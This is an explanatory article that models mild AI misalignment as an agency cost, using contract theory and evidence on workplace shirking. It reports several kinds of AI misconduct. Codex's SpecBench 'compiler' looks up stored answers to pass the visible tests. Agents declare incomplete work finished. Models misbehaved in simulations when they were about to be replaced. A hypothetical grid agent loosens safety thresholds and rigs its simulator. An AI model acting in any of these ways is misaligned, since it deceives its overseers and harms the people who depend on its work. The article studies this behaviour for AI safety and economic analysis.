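# Agency costs as a model of widespread mild AI misalignment

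## Agency costs and mild AI misalignment defined

An agency cost is what people lose when they rely on someone else to do a job and cannot fully see how that person does it. Economists developed the idea to study company managers, employees and contractors. Researchers in law, economics and AI safety now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing software or arranging travel, with little human supervision. Much of the worry about these agents is that they may be misaligned, meaning that they behave differently from how the people in charge of them want. The best-known worry is that a misaligned system will take power from people. The agency-cost model suits a more ordinary possibility, in which many AI agents do most of what people ask but fall short on the rest in ways that are hard to notice, so that people lose value a little at a time.

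Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) recorded an example in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests that the agent could run. They withheld a second set of tests, which combined the same features in the way a real user would. One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it produced recognises each test program and prints the stored answer instead of translating the code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

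Tricks this deliberate were rare in the experiment. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a more everyday pattern in which an AI agent given a large task leaves out the harder parts and then says it has finished.

In the compiler case, the developer who sets the task is the principal, the party that delegates, and Codex is the agent, the party that does the work. A developer with only the visible tests to go on would face two gaps in knowledge. The first is hidden action, where the principal sees the test score but not the steps behind it. The developer could open the file, but coding agents now write more than anyone can properly review, so in practice developers have to rely on the test score. The second is hidden information, meaning facts about the agent that the principal lacks when choosing it, such as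 whether it can write a C compiler at all. Economists call the problems that result from hidden action "moral hazard" and those that result from hidden information "adverse selection."

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) traces both gaps to the way AI agents work. An agent acts on text in its context window, the limited amount of material it can take in at once, and its supervisor may never see that text. The supervisor may not see the agent's written reasoning either, and the agent's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that nobody can easily interpret. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares the buyer of an AI agent to an employer who knows less about a job candidate's competence than the candidate does. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a candidate usually knows her own weak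 spots, while Kolt says that what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question.

### The three parts of an agency cost

The standard definition comes from corporate finance. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked what a company's owners lose when a manager runs it for them. If both sides look after their own interests, they reasoned, the manager will not always choose what is best for the owners. They defined the cost of this as a sum:

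agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

Monitoring cost is what the principal spends to keep the agent acting in the principal's interest. Jensen and Meckling included budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation, so removing the installed compiler from Codex's machine would count as monitoring. Bonding cost is what the agent spends to assure the principal of good conduct or to guarantee compensation for bad conduct. A manager who hires independent auditors to vouch for the accounts incurs a bonding cost. Residual loss is the money value of the harm that remains after both sides have taken the precautions worth taking.

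Suppose a firm asks an AI agent for a software tool that would be worth $10,000 if the agent did its honest best. The agent skips an awkward part and reports that the job is done. The firm can pay an engineer to read the code. The agent has no money to pledge, so its vendor does the bonding by paying for an outside audit of the agent's activity logs.

| Precautions | Monitoring | Bonding | Residual loss | Agency cost |
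|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests only | $0 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Half a day of code review, plus audit | $600 | $200 | $1,500 | $2,300 |
| Two days of code review, plus audit | $2,400 | $200 | $500 | $3,100 |

The firm does best with half a day of review. Extending review to two days would cost another $1,800 and save only $1,000. So a sensible firm knowingly accepts $1,500 of bad work. Jensen and Meckling made the same point about managers, writing that failing to maximise the value of the firm is "perfectly consistent with efficiency". The loss from AI agents therefore depends on the cost of review as well as on how the agents behave. If review became ten times cheaper, an agent that behaved the same way would cost the firm much less.

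Delegation can still be the right choice despite an agency cost of $2,300, which is measured against an imaginary agent that needs no watching. The firm receives a tool worth $8,500, and it may have had no cheaper way to get one.

### Rent, loss and lack of ability

The principal's loss is easy to confuse with the agent's gain. An agency rent is the agent's gain beyond the least it would accept for the job. Suppose a human contractor had built the tool for the lowest fee he would accept to do it properly, but had skipped the awkward part to save himself $300 worth of effort. His rent is $300, while the firm's residual loss is $1,500, because the missing part was worth far more to the firm than the saved effort was to him.

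Rent can also arise without bad work, as when an employer pays a bonus well above the going rate and gets excellent results. Hidden effort may not always produce rent. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) at first wrote that imperfect monitoring and diverging interests ensure agents some rent. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed to a lecture model in which both conditions hold but the agent earns no rent, because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and so holds all the bargaining power. Carlier and Davidson changed "will get" to "could get", but still thought some rent was likely in practice, since eliminating it would require near-perfect competition between agents.

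The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* divide the cost of giving an agent incentives into rents and risk-sharing. Pay that depends on results exposes the agent to bad luck, and a cautious agent asks for more money to bear that risk. The extra money only makes up for the risk, so the agent is no better off, and the principal is poorer even without paying any rent.

An AI agent's rent could be much smaller than its principal's loss. Codex gained nothing it could spend by using a table of stored answers, but a developer relying on the result would have had no working compiler. Adding up the rents of AI agents would badly understate what their principals lose. The rents still matter because they measure what the agents might accumulate.

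Honest failure is neither an agency cost nor misalignment. An agent that does its best and cannot manage the job disappoints its principal, but closer monitoring would not recover the shortfall. Agency cost should therefore be measured against an agent of the same ability that does exactly what the principal wants. The compiler case allows a rough split between agency cost and inability. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Replacing it with the table lost those 43 points, which an agent of equal ability could have kept. The remaining 57 points may reflect inability or honest work that Codex could have done but did not, and the test scores cannot settle which. The set-up also contributed to the replacement, because a search program managed Codex's attempts and kept whichever version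 scored higher on the visible tests.

Most failures in the experiment were harder to classify. Agents building a database often wrote separate code for each command, which passed that command's test but failed when a query combined commands. One such database scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden scores on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, which suggests that the agents had the ability to combine features but had lacked a reason to use it. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and the agents seem to have had real difficulty there. The database result is not conclusive, because the new tests also revealed mistakes, which would have helped an agent that was trying but confused.

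### Mild misalignment and scheming

Mild misalignment is a persistent tendency to fall short of the principal's aims, or to depart from them, in small ways and without trying to seize power. A single slip does not qualify, and neither does a shortfall that lack of ability fully explains. "Mild" refers to the agent's limited ambition, and the damage can still be severe. For example, an agent trying only to finish its task could skip a check in a hospital's dosing software and cause a patient's death.

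Redwood Research describes something similar when it calls AI systems misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work, play down problems and stop early. It calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, which means making work look successful even when this may undermine other aims. It suspects that most of this comes from a mix of habits rewarded in training, rather than from one coherent goal or any intent to sabotage. It also concedes that in many of its examples, poor alignment is hard to distinguish from poor ability.

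According to the paper, when a user asks Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether it completed the full instructions, the model typically admits at once that it did not. So it can recognise that the work is incomplete, although it may not have been aware of this when it declared the work finished. The quick admission also makes a long-running deception seem less likely, since a deceptive agent would have reason to keep claiming it had finished.

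Scheming is deception of that kind, in which an AI system hides misaligned aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later or unseen. Safety researchers worry most about scheming for takeover, in which the system behaves well until people can no longer stop it from acting against them. Rauba and colleagues use "scheming" more broadly, for any secret pursuit of an AI agent's own goals, including deliberate underperformance, and treat all of it as a form of agency loss. The broad definition suits their argument that economics already has tools for the problem, but it groups an agent that inflates its test score with one that is waiting for a chance to take over.

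An agent that cuts corners does so wherever it expects not to be checked, so its lapses appear throughout its ordinary work. A competent schemer would do its ordinary work carefully, because visible sloppiness invites scrutiny and does nothing for its goals. Widespread small lapses are therefore weak evidence of scheming, though they do not rule it out. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, one participant agreed that the AI systems of the time were very unlikely to be schemers.

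### Payoffs short of takeover

People shirk because effort is unpleasant. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents have no built-in dislike of work, and that designers might in principle choose rewards that remove any temptation to shirk. They explain that this may fail because no designer can write a reward that covers every situation, just as no lawyer can write a contract that does, and because modern training leaves designers unsure what the finished system is trying to achieve.

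An AI agent can therefore gain from misconduct even if it doesn't dislike work or want power. The most obvious gain is a better score. Codex's lookup table beat its genuine compiler by 97% to 53% on the tests that counted, so the table was kept instead of the compiler. An agent can also gain by doing less work. Redwood Research guesses that training may penalise long answers or cut them off, which would reward an agent for finding excuses to finish. Continued deployment is another possible gain. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models misbehaved after learning that their operators were about to replace them. Carlier and Davidson add computing capacity, which could play the role that wages play in models of human agents. The agent's rent would then be whatever capacity it can use for its own purposes.

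Misconduct can have a "payoff" without the model planning it. If graders reward work that looks complete, training strengthens any habit that makes it look that way, including leaving failures out of the final report. Concealment accompanies the misconduct because graders don't reward shortcuts they can see.

This conduct should be much more common than attempts at takeover. Almost every task offers a chance to save effort or inflate a result, and a shortcut requires no long-term plan or waiting for the right moment. Training can reward shortcuts thousands of times, whereas a successful takeover never happens in training. Principals will also let much of this conduct pass because, past a certain point, closer monitoring costs more than it recovers (see the table). The harm per case should usually be smaller, because the loss rarely exceeds the value of the task and the principal can still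 reject the work or switch to another agent. These arguments are about incentives, and finding out how common the conduct is requires observation.

Small losses can still add up. A firm that delegated 1,000 jobs like the one in the table would bear an agency cost of $2.3 million. In a human workforce, one person's carelessness may offset another's diligence, but many AI agents are copies of the same model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies may make correlated mistakes, which do not cancel out.

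The other question is whether the losses stay limited. Carlier and Davidson point out in a footnote that if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, the great harm she does doesn't count as agency rent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told them that this was roughly his concern. He thinks AI systems could collect rents of an ordinary size and leave people richer in absolute terms, yet end up with enough influence to compete with people. Redwood Research sees a more direct route to serious harm, in which training teaches AI systems to pursue apparent success over longer and longer periods, until tampering with the people who judge the results becomes one way to achieve it.

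## What contract theory says about an agent who shirks

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how a principal should pay and supervise an agent whose work it can only partly see. The size of the agency cost it predicts depends heavily on the models' assumptions. In some models, a principal whose measure of success is slightly wrong loses a few per cent of the job's value, while in others an equally small error does unlimited damage once the agent pursues the measure far enough.

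### The wage that stops a worker shirking

The simplest case is a worker who either makes an effort or does nothing. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked what wage would persuade such a worker to make the effort when the employer catches shirkers only some of the time. They assumed that workers are identical, don't mind risk, and care only about their income minus the cost of effort. The employer fires any shirker it catches, because a pay cut would only tempt the worker to shirk again. A fired worker lives on an outside income, such as unemployment benefit, until another job turns up. With a day as the unit of time, the model needs seven quantities:

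- w, the daily wage
- w₀, the outside income per day
- e, the cost of effort to the worker, in money per day
- q, the detection rate, which is the chance per day that the employer catches a shirker
- a, the chance per day that an unemployed worker finds a job
- b, the chance per day that a worker leaves or loses the job for reasons other than shirking
- r, the rate at which the worker discounts future income

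Shirking saves the worker e each day but carries a chance q of losing the job. If having the job is worth D more than being unemployed, effort pays only when qD is at least e, so D must be at least e/q. An honest worker is better off than an unemployed one by w − w₀ − e a day. That advantage does not last for ever, because the job may end anyway, the unemployed worker may find another, and later income counts for less. The value of the job is therefore D = (w − w₀ − e)/(a + b + r). Putting the two statements together gives the no-shirking condition:

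w ≥ w₀ + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)

An employer who could watch the worker constantly would pay only w₀ + e. The last term in the wage is a premium above that amount, which makes the job worth keeping. It is an agency rent because the worker would have accepted less.

Suppose effort costs the worker $10 a day, a fired worker takes 25 days on average to find another job (a = 0.04), jobs last 100 days on average (b = 0.01), and discounting is negligible (r ≈ 0). Then a + b + r ≈ 0.05.

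| Detection rate q | Average time to catch a shirker | Premium per day | Wage above outside income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 days | $5 | $15 |
| 0.05 | 20 days | $10 | $20 |
| 0.02 | 50 days | $25 | $35 |

The premium is five times as large when detection is one-fifth as likely. Nobody shirks at these wages, so an outside observer would see no lost output, but the employer in the bottom row still pays an extra $25 a day because it can't monitor its workers better. Counting incidents of bad work can therefore miss most of the cost of hidden action.

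The threat of dismissal deters shirking only if losing the job would leave the worker worse off. If a fired worker could find an equally good job at once, a would be enormous and no affordable wage would prevent shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz concluded that imperfect monitoring makes some unemployment unavoidable. The rates in the example correspond to 20% unemployment, and reducing that to 10% would double the premium at every detection rate. An AI agent has no wage to lose and no unemployment to fear, so the condition applies to it only if something else takes the place of both.

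Shapiro and Stiglitz also assumed that a shirker produces nothing, or at least too little to be worth employing. A mildly misaligned agent still does most of its job, so the employer may do better to tolerate its shirking. At a detection rate of 0.02, the employer must pay a diligent worker $15 a day more than a shirker would accept. (This gap is smaller than the $35 in the table because even a shirker can hold out for a well-paid job elsewhere.) If the extra effort is worth $12 a day to the employer, that is more than it costs the worker but less than the $15 needed to secure it, so the employer puts up with the shirking.

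### Bonds and deferred pay

An employer pays less to deter shirking if the worker puts up the money at stake. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered police and other enforcers who might take bribes. They proposed that a government could either monitor enforcers and pay them well enough to make honesty attractive, or give them a share of the compensation that victims claim.

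Becker and Stigler's pay scheme is easiest to see over two periods. Suppose an officer serves for two years, could accept a $1,000 bribe in each, and has a one in five chance of being caught and fired each time. Being fired must cost the officer $5,000 to outweigh the bribe, because a one in five chance of losing $5,000 costs $1,000 on average. Pay in the final year must therefore exceed the officer's next-best income by $5,000. Ignoring interest, the first year needs no premium, because an officer caught then would already forfeit the $5,000 due later. A single payment at the end deters both bribes, much as a pension does.

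The government can recover even that payment by asking each officer to deposit $5,000 on joining. Honest officers get their deposit back and earn no rent. The required stake is the temptation divided by the chance of detection, the same ratio as e/q in the no-shirking condition. In the wage example, it is $100 when the detection rate is 0.10 and $500 when the rate is 0.02.

Shapiro and Stiglitz gave two reasons why employers seldom rely on such bonds. Many workers cannot afford one, particularly when shirking is rarely detected and the bond must therefore be large. More fundamentally, the employer would gain by falsely accusing a worker of shirking and keeping the deposit, and no court could easily tell who was right. Wages that rise with seniority have the same weakness, because the employer is tempted to fire workers just before their high-paid years begin. Concern for their reputation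 restrains employers somewhat, but job applicants cannot easily tell a fair dismissal from an unfair one.

Deferred pay also leaves new recruits with little to lose unless they post a bond at the start. Akerlof and Katz found that in several stylised cases a firm does better to pay a wage premium than to accept shirking early in the contract. All of these arrangements still require detection, because the necessary wage or bond grows without limit as the chance of catching misconduct approaches zero.

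### Rewarding only what can be measured

A model in which the agent either works or idles leaves out the possibility that he does the wrong work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent several tasks and lets the principal measure performance on only some of them. The agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. Unlike most earlier models, this one assumes that the agent will do some work without a bonus, because people enjoy working up to a point.

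Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a scheme that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. The bonus rewards drilling for the test but not writing or open discussion. If these activities compete for the teacher's time and energy, the bonus raises scores partly by taking hours away from everything the test leaves out. It can also reward conduct that isn't teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. Codex did something comparable when it stored the expected output of the visible compiler tests.

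For an agent who doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best bonus reduces to:

best bonus = B₁ − dB₂

Here B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and d is the unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour of drilling is worth $10 to a school and an hour of discussion is worth $15. If the two don't compete (d = 0), the school should pay $10 for each hour of drilling. If an hour of drilling displaces half an hour of discussion, the best bonus falls to $2.50. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the best bonus is minus $2, so the school should discourage drilling even though drilling has some value. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the bonus should exceed $10.

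Holmstrom and Milgrom then described a case in which the best bonus is exactly zero. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor finds both equally tiring per hour, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality. With a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either and will divide a reasonable day's work as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is zero even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on the usual reason for weak incentives, which is that they protect a cautious agent from bad luck.

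Weak incentives are therefore best when an important part of the job is hard to measure, the parts compete for the agent's attention, and the agent will do decent work without a bonus. The last condition matters most, because a contractor who does only what earns extra pay will do nothing for a fixed fee. AI agents may meet this condition, since they have no built-in dislike of work, but a model whose training has rewarded measured results may favour the measured parts of a task over the unmeasured ones.

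The principal can also change the job instead of the pay. An employer that cannot reward the neglected work can forbid the activities that compete with that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why a salesperson on commission may be allowed to run personal errands during the day while an official on a fixed salary is not. They also found that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and the other the rest, so that a strong bonus for the first job doesn't draw effort away from the second. Measuring the neglected work better also helps, as it did when Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to their database task.

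Pay in fast-food chains is consistent with the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees, who own their restaurants, typically keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus on sales or profit. A sales bonus would encourage a salaried manager to neglect the building or the customers' goodwill, because the manager, unlike a franchisee, would not bear the later loss.

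A principal can also offset poor measurement through its choice of agent. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a manager with biased preferences can be worth appointing when performance measurement is asymmetric. This challenges the conventional advice that a company with several goals should appoint a manager who shares its investors' priorities.

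### How much value a distorted proxy loses

The multitask model explains the direction of the damage but gives no simple measure of its size. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that a contract based on a proxy for the principal's objective generally falls short of the ideal, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. His papers from 2000 and 2002 expressed the gap between the proxy and the objective as an angle.

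Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through a version with two tasks. The agent puts effort a₁ into one task and a₂ into the other, and the principal pays a bonus β for each unit of the proxy:

value to the principal = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

proxy = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

cost of effort = ½a₁² + ½a₂²

Value and the proxy both rise linearly with effort, while the cost of effort rises with its square. Luck affects both results but not the choices of either side, because both are risk-neutral. The agent's best effort levels on the two tasks are a₁ = βg₁ and a₂ = βg₂, where β is the bonus rate and g₁ and g₂ are the proxy's weights. A larger bonus makes the agent work harder at both tasks but doesn't change the ratio between them, which depends only on the weights.

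The surplus is the value to the principal minus the cost of effort, for which the principal has to compensate the agent. The weights (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) can be drawn as two arrows with an angle θ between them. If |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows, the best bonus is (|f|/|g|)cos θ. The ratio of lengths only corrects for the units of the proxy, so a score that runs to 1,000 instead of 100 needs a smaller bonus and does no harm. The angle cannot be corrected in this way. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, proved that the best bonus produces a share cos²θ of the ideal surplus, which is ½|f|². Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable and the proxy gives full weight to one but less to the other:

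| Weight on the second task, relative to the first | Angle θ | Share of ideal surplus | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0° | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 10° | 97% | 3% |
| 27% | 30° | 75% | 25% |
| 0% | 45° | 50% | 50% |

An angle of a few degrees between the proxy and the true objective reduces surplus very little. A proxy that undervalues half of the job by 30% still delivers 97% of the ideal surplus. This is probably the strongest theoretical support for treating mild misalignment as a tolerable loss.

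It holds only if the principal sets the incentive at the right strength. Suppose the bonus is k times the best one. Effort and value then rise in proportion to k, while the cost of effort rises with k². At the best bonus, value is twice the cost of effort, so the surplus is 2k − k² times the surplus at the best bonus.

| Bonus as a multiple of the best (k) | Surplus relative to the best bonus | Share of ideal at 10° | Share of ideal at 30° |
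|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 73% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 73% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | −300% | −291% | −225% |

A bonus at twice the best strength makes delegation worth nothing, however good the proxy, and a stronger one makes it harmful. Small errors in either direction reduce the surplus equally, but only a bonus that is too strong can push the surplus below zero, and there is no limit to how far it can fall. A principal who is very unsure of the right strength should therefore favour a weaker bonus.

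The angle also depends on what the agent is able to do. Suppose a proxy weights two useful tasks perfectly, but the agent discovers a trick that creates no value and raises the proxy three times as fast as honest effort. The weights are now (1, 1, 0) for value and (1, 1, 3) for the proxy. Even after the principal adjusts the bonus, only 18% of the ideal surplus remains. If the principal hasn't noticed the trick and leaves the measure and the bonus unchanged, the bonus is 5.5 times too strong, and the surplus falls to minus 3.5 times the ideal. A proxy that worked well for a less capable agent can therefore cause losses with a more capable one.

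A proxy that has correlated with value in the past can still reward the wrong actions. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, but someone paid on earnings will still neglect investments that pay off only in later years. A proxy should therefore be judged by whether the actions that raise it are the ones that create value.

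The cosine formula also assumes that effort on one task does not make the other any harder, so it leaves out the competition for attention that is central to the multitask model. Budde's more general formula drops this assumption. For a proxy that ignores one of two equally valuable tasks, the original formula gives 50% of the ideal surplus. If the cost of effort includes an extra ½a₁a₂, so that work on either task makes the other more tiring, the general formula gives 25%. The agent then puts negative effort into the ignored task, as a machine operator does by wearing out equipment to raise output. When the tasks make each other easier, the loss is smaller than the original formula implies.

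Schnedler (2003), in *On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping For B*, found that when agents dislike risk and find some tasks more burdensome than others, a proxy that deliberately overweights certain tasks can produce a better division of effort than the most faithful proxy. The figures of 3% and 25% are a guide to how losses grow with distortion, and losses in real jobs could be considerably smaller or larger.

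### When optimising a proxy does unlimited harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reached a much more pessimistic result from a similar starting point. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. It keeps changing the world until it can't raise the proxy any further.

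Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only revenue and engagement into the proxy because the others are hard to measure. The true value of the site at first rises along with the proxy, then levels off and falls as the system increasingly sacrifices diversity and well-being. The same happened with every pair of attributes the researchers tried as the proxy.

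Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this must happen. For any level of value, however low, fully optimising the proxy will push the true value below that level if the proxy omits at least one attribute and that attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. This is usually because of diminishing returns, since the robot adds to things the person already has in plenty and takes from things that are becoming scarce.

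An example with two attributes, x and y, shows the mechanism. Their sum can be at most zero, so more of one eventually means less of the other. The true value is −exp(−x) − exp(−y), where exp is the exponential function. The robot starts at x = −2 and y = 2, and its proxy is x alone.

| x (in the proxy) | y (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
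| 5 | −5 | −148 |
| 10 | −10 | −22,026 |

The robot helps until it reaches the middle, then undoes the gain, and after that causes a net loss. The proxy rises throughout. If y had a floor at −5, the damage would stop at −148. The loss is therefore "unbounded" only if the neglected attribute has no floor, or one so low that it hardly matters. If the neglected attribute is the tidiness of some code, the floor may be close, because the worst outcome is that someone throws the code away.

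Several assumptions separate this result from Baker's few per cent. Baker's agent adds new effort, which in the simple version takes nothing from the tasks the proxy ignores, whereas the robot moves resources that the person already values. Value in Baker's model is also linear. If it were linear in the robot's world too, raising one attribute at the expense of another could help or hurt, depending on which one the proxy included. Diminishing returns make every incomplete proxy harmful in the end.

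In both models, moderate pursuit of a decent proxy is useful and extreme pursuit is harmful. The most important difference is whether the principal controls how far the agent goes. Baker's agent stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than the bonus pays, and the principal chooses the bonus. The robot has no cost of effort and doesn't stop short of the maximum. Without a limit on the strength of the incentive, Baker's model also allows unlimited losses, as the table for k shows. The robot's principal, in turn, would end with a net gain by switching it off near the peak.

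The harm also takes a different form. In Baker's basic model, a stronger bonus always produces more value as long as the angle is below 90 degrees, and the loss comes from paying for effort that isn't worth its cost. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal ends up with less than before the robot began, so withholding payment would not repair the damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it found it, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to arrange when nobody can list all the attributes. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement up to a point, provided the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates, wastes nothing, and does not interfere with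 the person's ability to correct it. Without the no-waste condition, the best choice under their worst-case analysis is to switch the robot off immediately.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extended the argument to agents judged purely by outcomes in a complicated world. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is judged by a proxy that counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes periodic simulations. Most cuts happen when a high sensor reading causes safety equipment to shut down part of the grid. A very capable agent, unlike an incompetent one, can reduce the count by loosening the safety thresholds and then alter the simulator so that the code still passes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy safe enough for an extremely capable agent would have to contain an impractical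 amount of information about what the designer wants. The basic version of the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They then let the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the amount of information needed could still be prohibitive.

They also proved what they call Goldilocks' Law, a counterpart to the result about k. If the starting policies differ in their true value, then however little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will produce a better result than having no capable agent. The theorem establishes that a useful level exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. In Baker's model, the principal can calculate the best bonus from the weights f and g, but a principal who knew all the weights in f would have little need for a proxy.

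## Shirking and monitoring measured in firms and public services

Contract theory explains why people shirk but not how much, and direct observation can't show the amount either, because workers would shirk little if their employer could see all of it. Economists therefore study cases where an employer changed how it paid or checked its workers. They compare the workers' behaviour before and after the change, or with that of workers whose conditions stayed the same. The difference measures only part of the original shirking, since some usually continues after the change.

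### Piece rates for installing car glass

The best-known case is Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995, new managers moved its installers from an hourly wage to a piece rate of about $20 per unit installed, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose.

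Only about half of this came from people working harder. Lazear's 1996 working paper splits the gain, using monthly records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Safelite phased the scheme in, so most installers worked under both systems and Lazear could compare each person's output before and after. The same installer fitted about 22% more glass on piece rates. (The working paper gives 20% for the individual gain and 36% for the total. Both come from a regression on logarithms, and in ordinary percentages they are 22% and 43%.)

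The rest came from a change in who worked there, which economists call selection. Under the hourly wage, a fast installer earned no more for being fast and so had a reason to look for another job. Piece rates gave the best installers a reason to stay and attracted others like them, while slower ones became more likely to leave. Someone who compared only the firm's total output before and after the switch would have attributed the whole gain to effort and estimated roughly twice as much shirking. Sick leave is an even clearer example of selection. Paid sick hours hardly changed for any given installer, but the total fell by almost 60% after the switch because the people who took the most sick leave had left.

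A 22% gain means that the installers had produced 18% less on hourly pay than on piece rates (22 ÷ 122). Safelite's loss was smaller because it had to pay for the harder work. A given installer's pay rose by about 10%, so the labour cost per unit fell by about 10%, not 18%.

Installing glass is also unusually well suited to piece rates. Units are easy to count, and Safelite already counted them with a computer system it had bought mainly to manage stock and reduce delays. Poor work soon showed up as a broken windscreen, and the installer responsible had to buy the new glass and fit it without pay. Lazear argued that firms which keep hourly wages presumably gain more from cheap monitoring or better quality than they lose in output.

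### Cameras in village schools

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011, *Incentives Work*) ran a randomised experiment with Seva Mandir, a charity that operates one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, India. A school closes when its teacher is absent. On unannounced visits before the experiment, 44% of teachers were absent.

Seva Mandir gave cameras to teachers at 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and heard the usual warning that they could be dismissed for repeated absence.

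Over the next 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time and comparison teachers 42%, so pupils in the camera schools got about a third more schooling. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, a modest gain. Holmstrom and Milgrom had described how rewarding one part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. The researchers looked for this effect and found no sign of it. When schools were open, teachers in both groups were equally likely to be teaching.

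The experiment changed monitoring and pay together, so comparing schools can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues instead compared attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. A teacher who has missed most of the month can no longer reach the eleventh day, so coming to school on the 30th earns nothing extra. On the 1st the count restarts, and attendance again counts toward the bonus. The camera is there on both days, so any change in attendance shows the effect of the money. The researchers used this pattern to build a model of teachers' choices, then set the bonus in it to zero. The model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, which had neither bonus nor camera, so the camera apparently did little on its own beyond making the payments possible.

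That fits the no-shirking condition, in which detection deters only workers who have something to lose. Seva Mandir had long threatened to dismiss absent teachers, but it fired nobody during the experiment.

Teachers in the comparison group knew about the cameras, and some may have stayed home out of resentment at being left out, which would have exaggerated the benefit. But their absence rate was about the same as before the experiment, so this effect was probably small. Some of the remaining 21% absence must have been due to illness or other good reasons, but the surprise visits don't show how much.

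### Audits and theft monitoring

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied monitoring but not pay. They studied telephone fundraisers who could claim pledges that no donor had made, and changed how often the firm appeared to check. A significant fraction cheated more when checks seemed rarer, as economic theory predicts. A substantial proportion did not change their behaviour, and whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the firm treated them. The experiment didn't measure how auditing affected productivity, so it doesn't estimate the firm's total loss.

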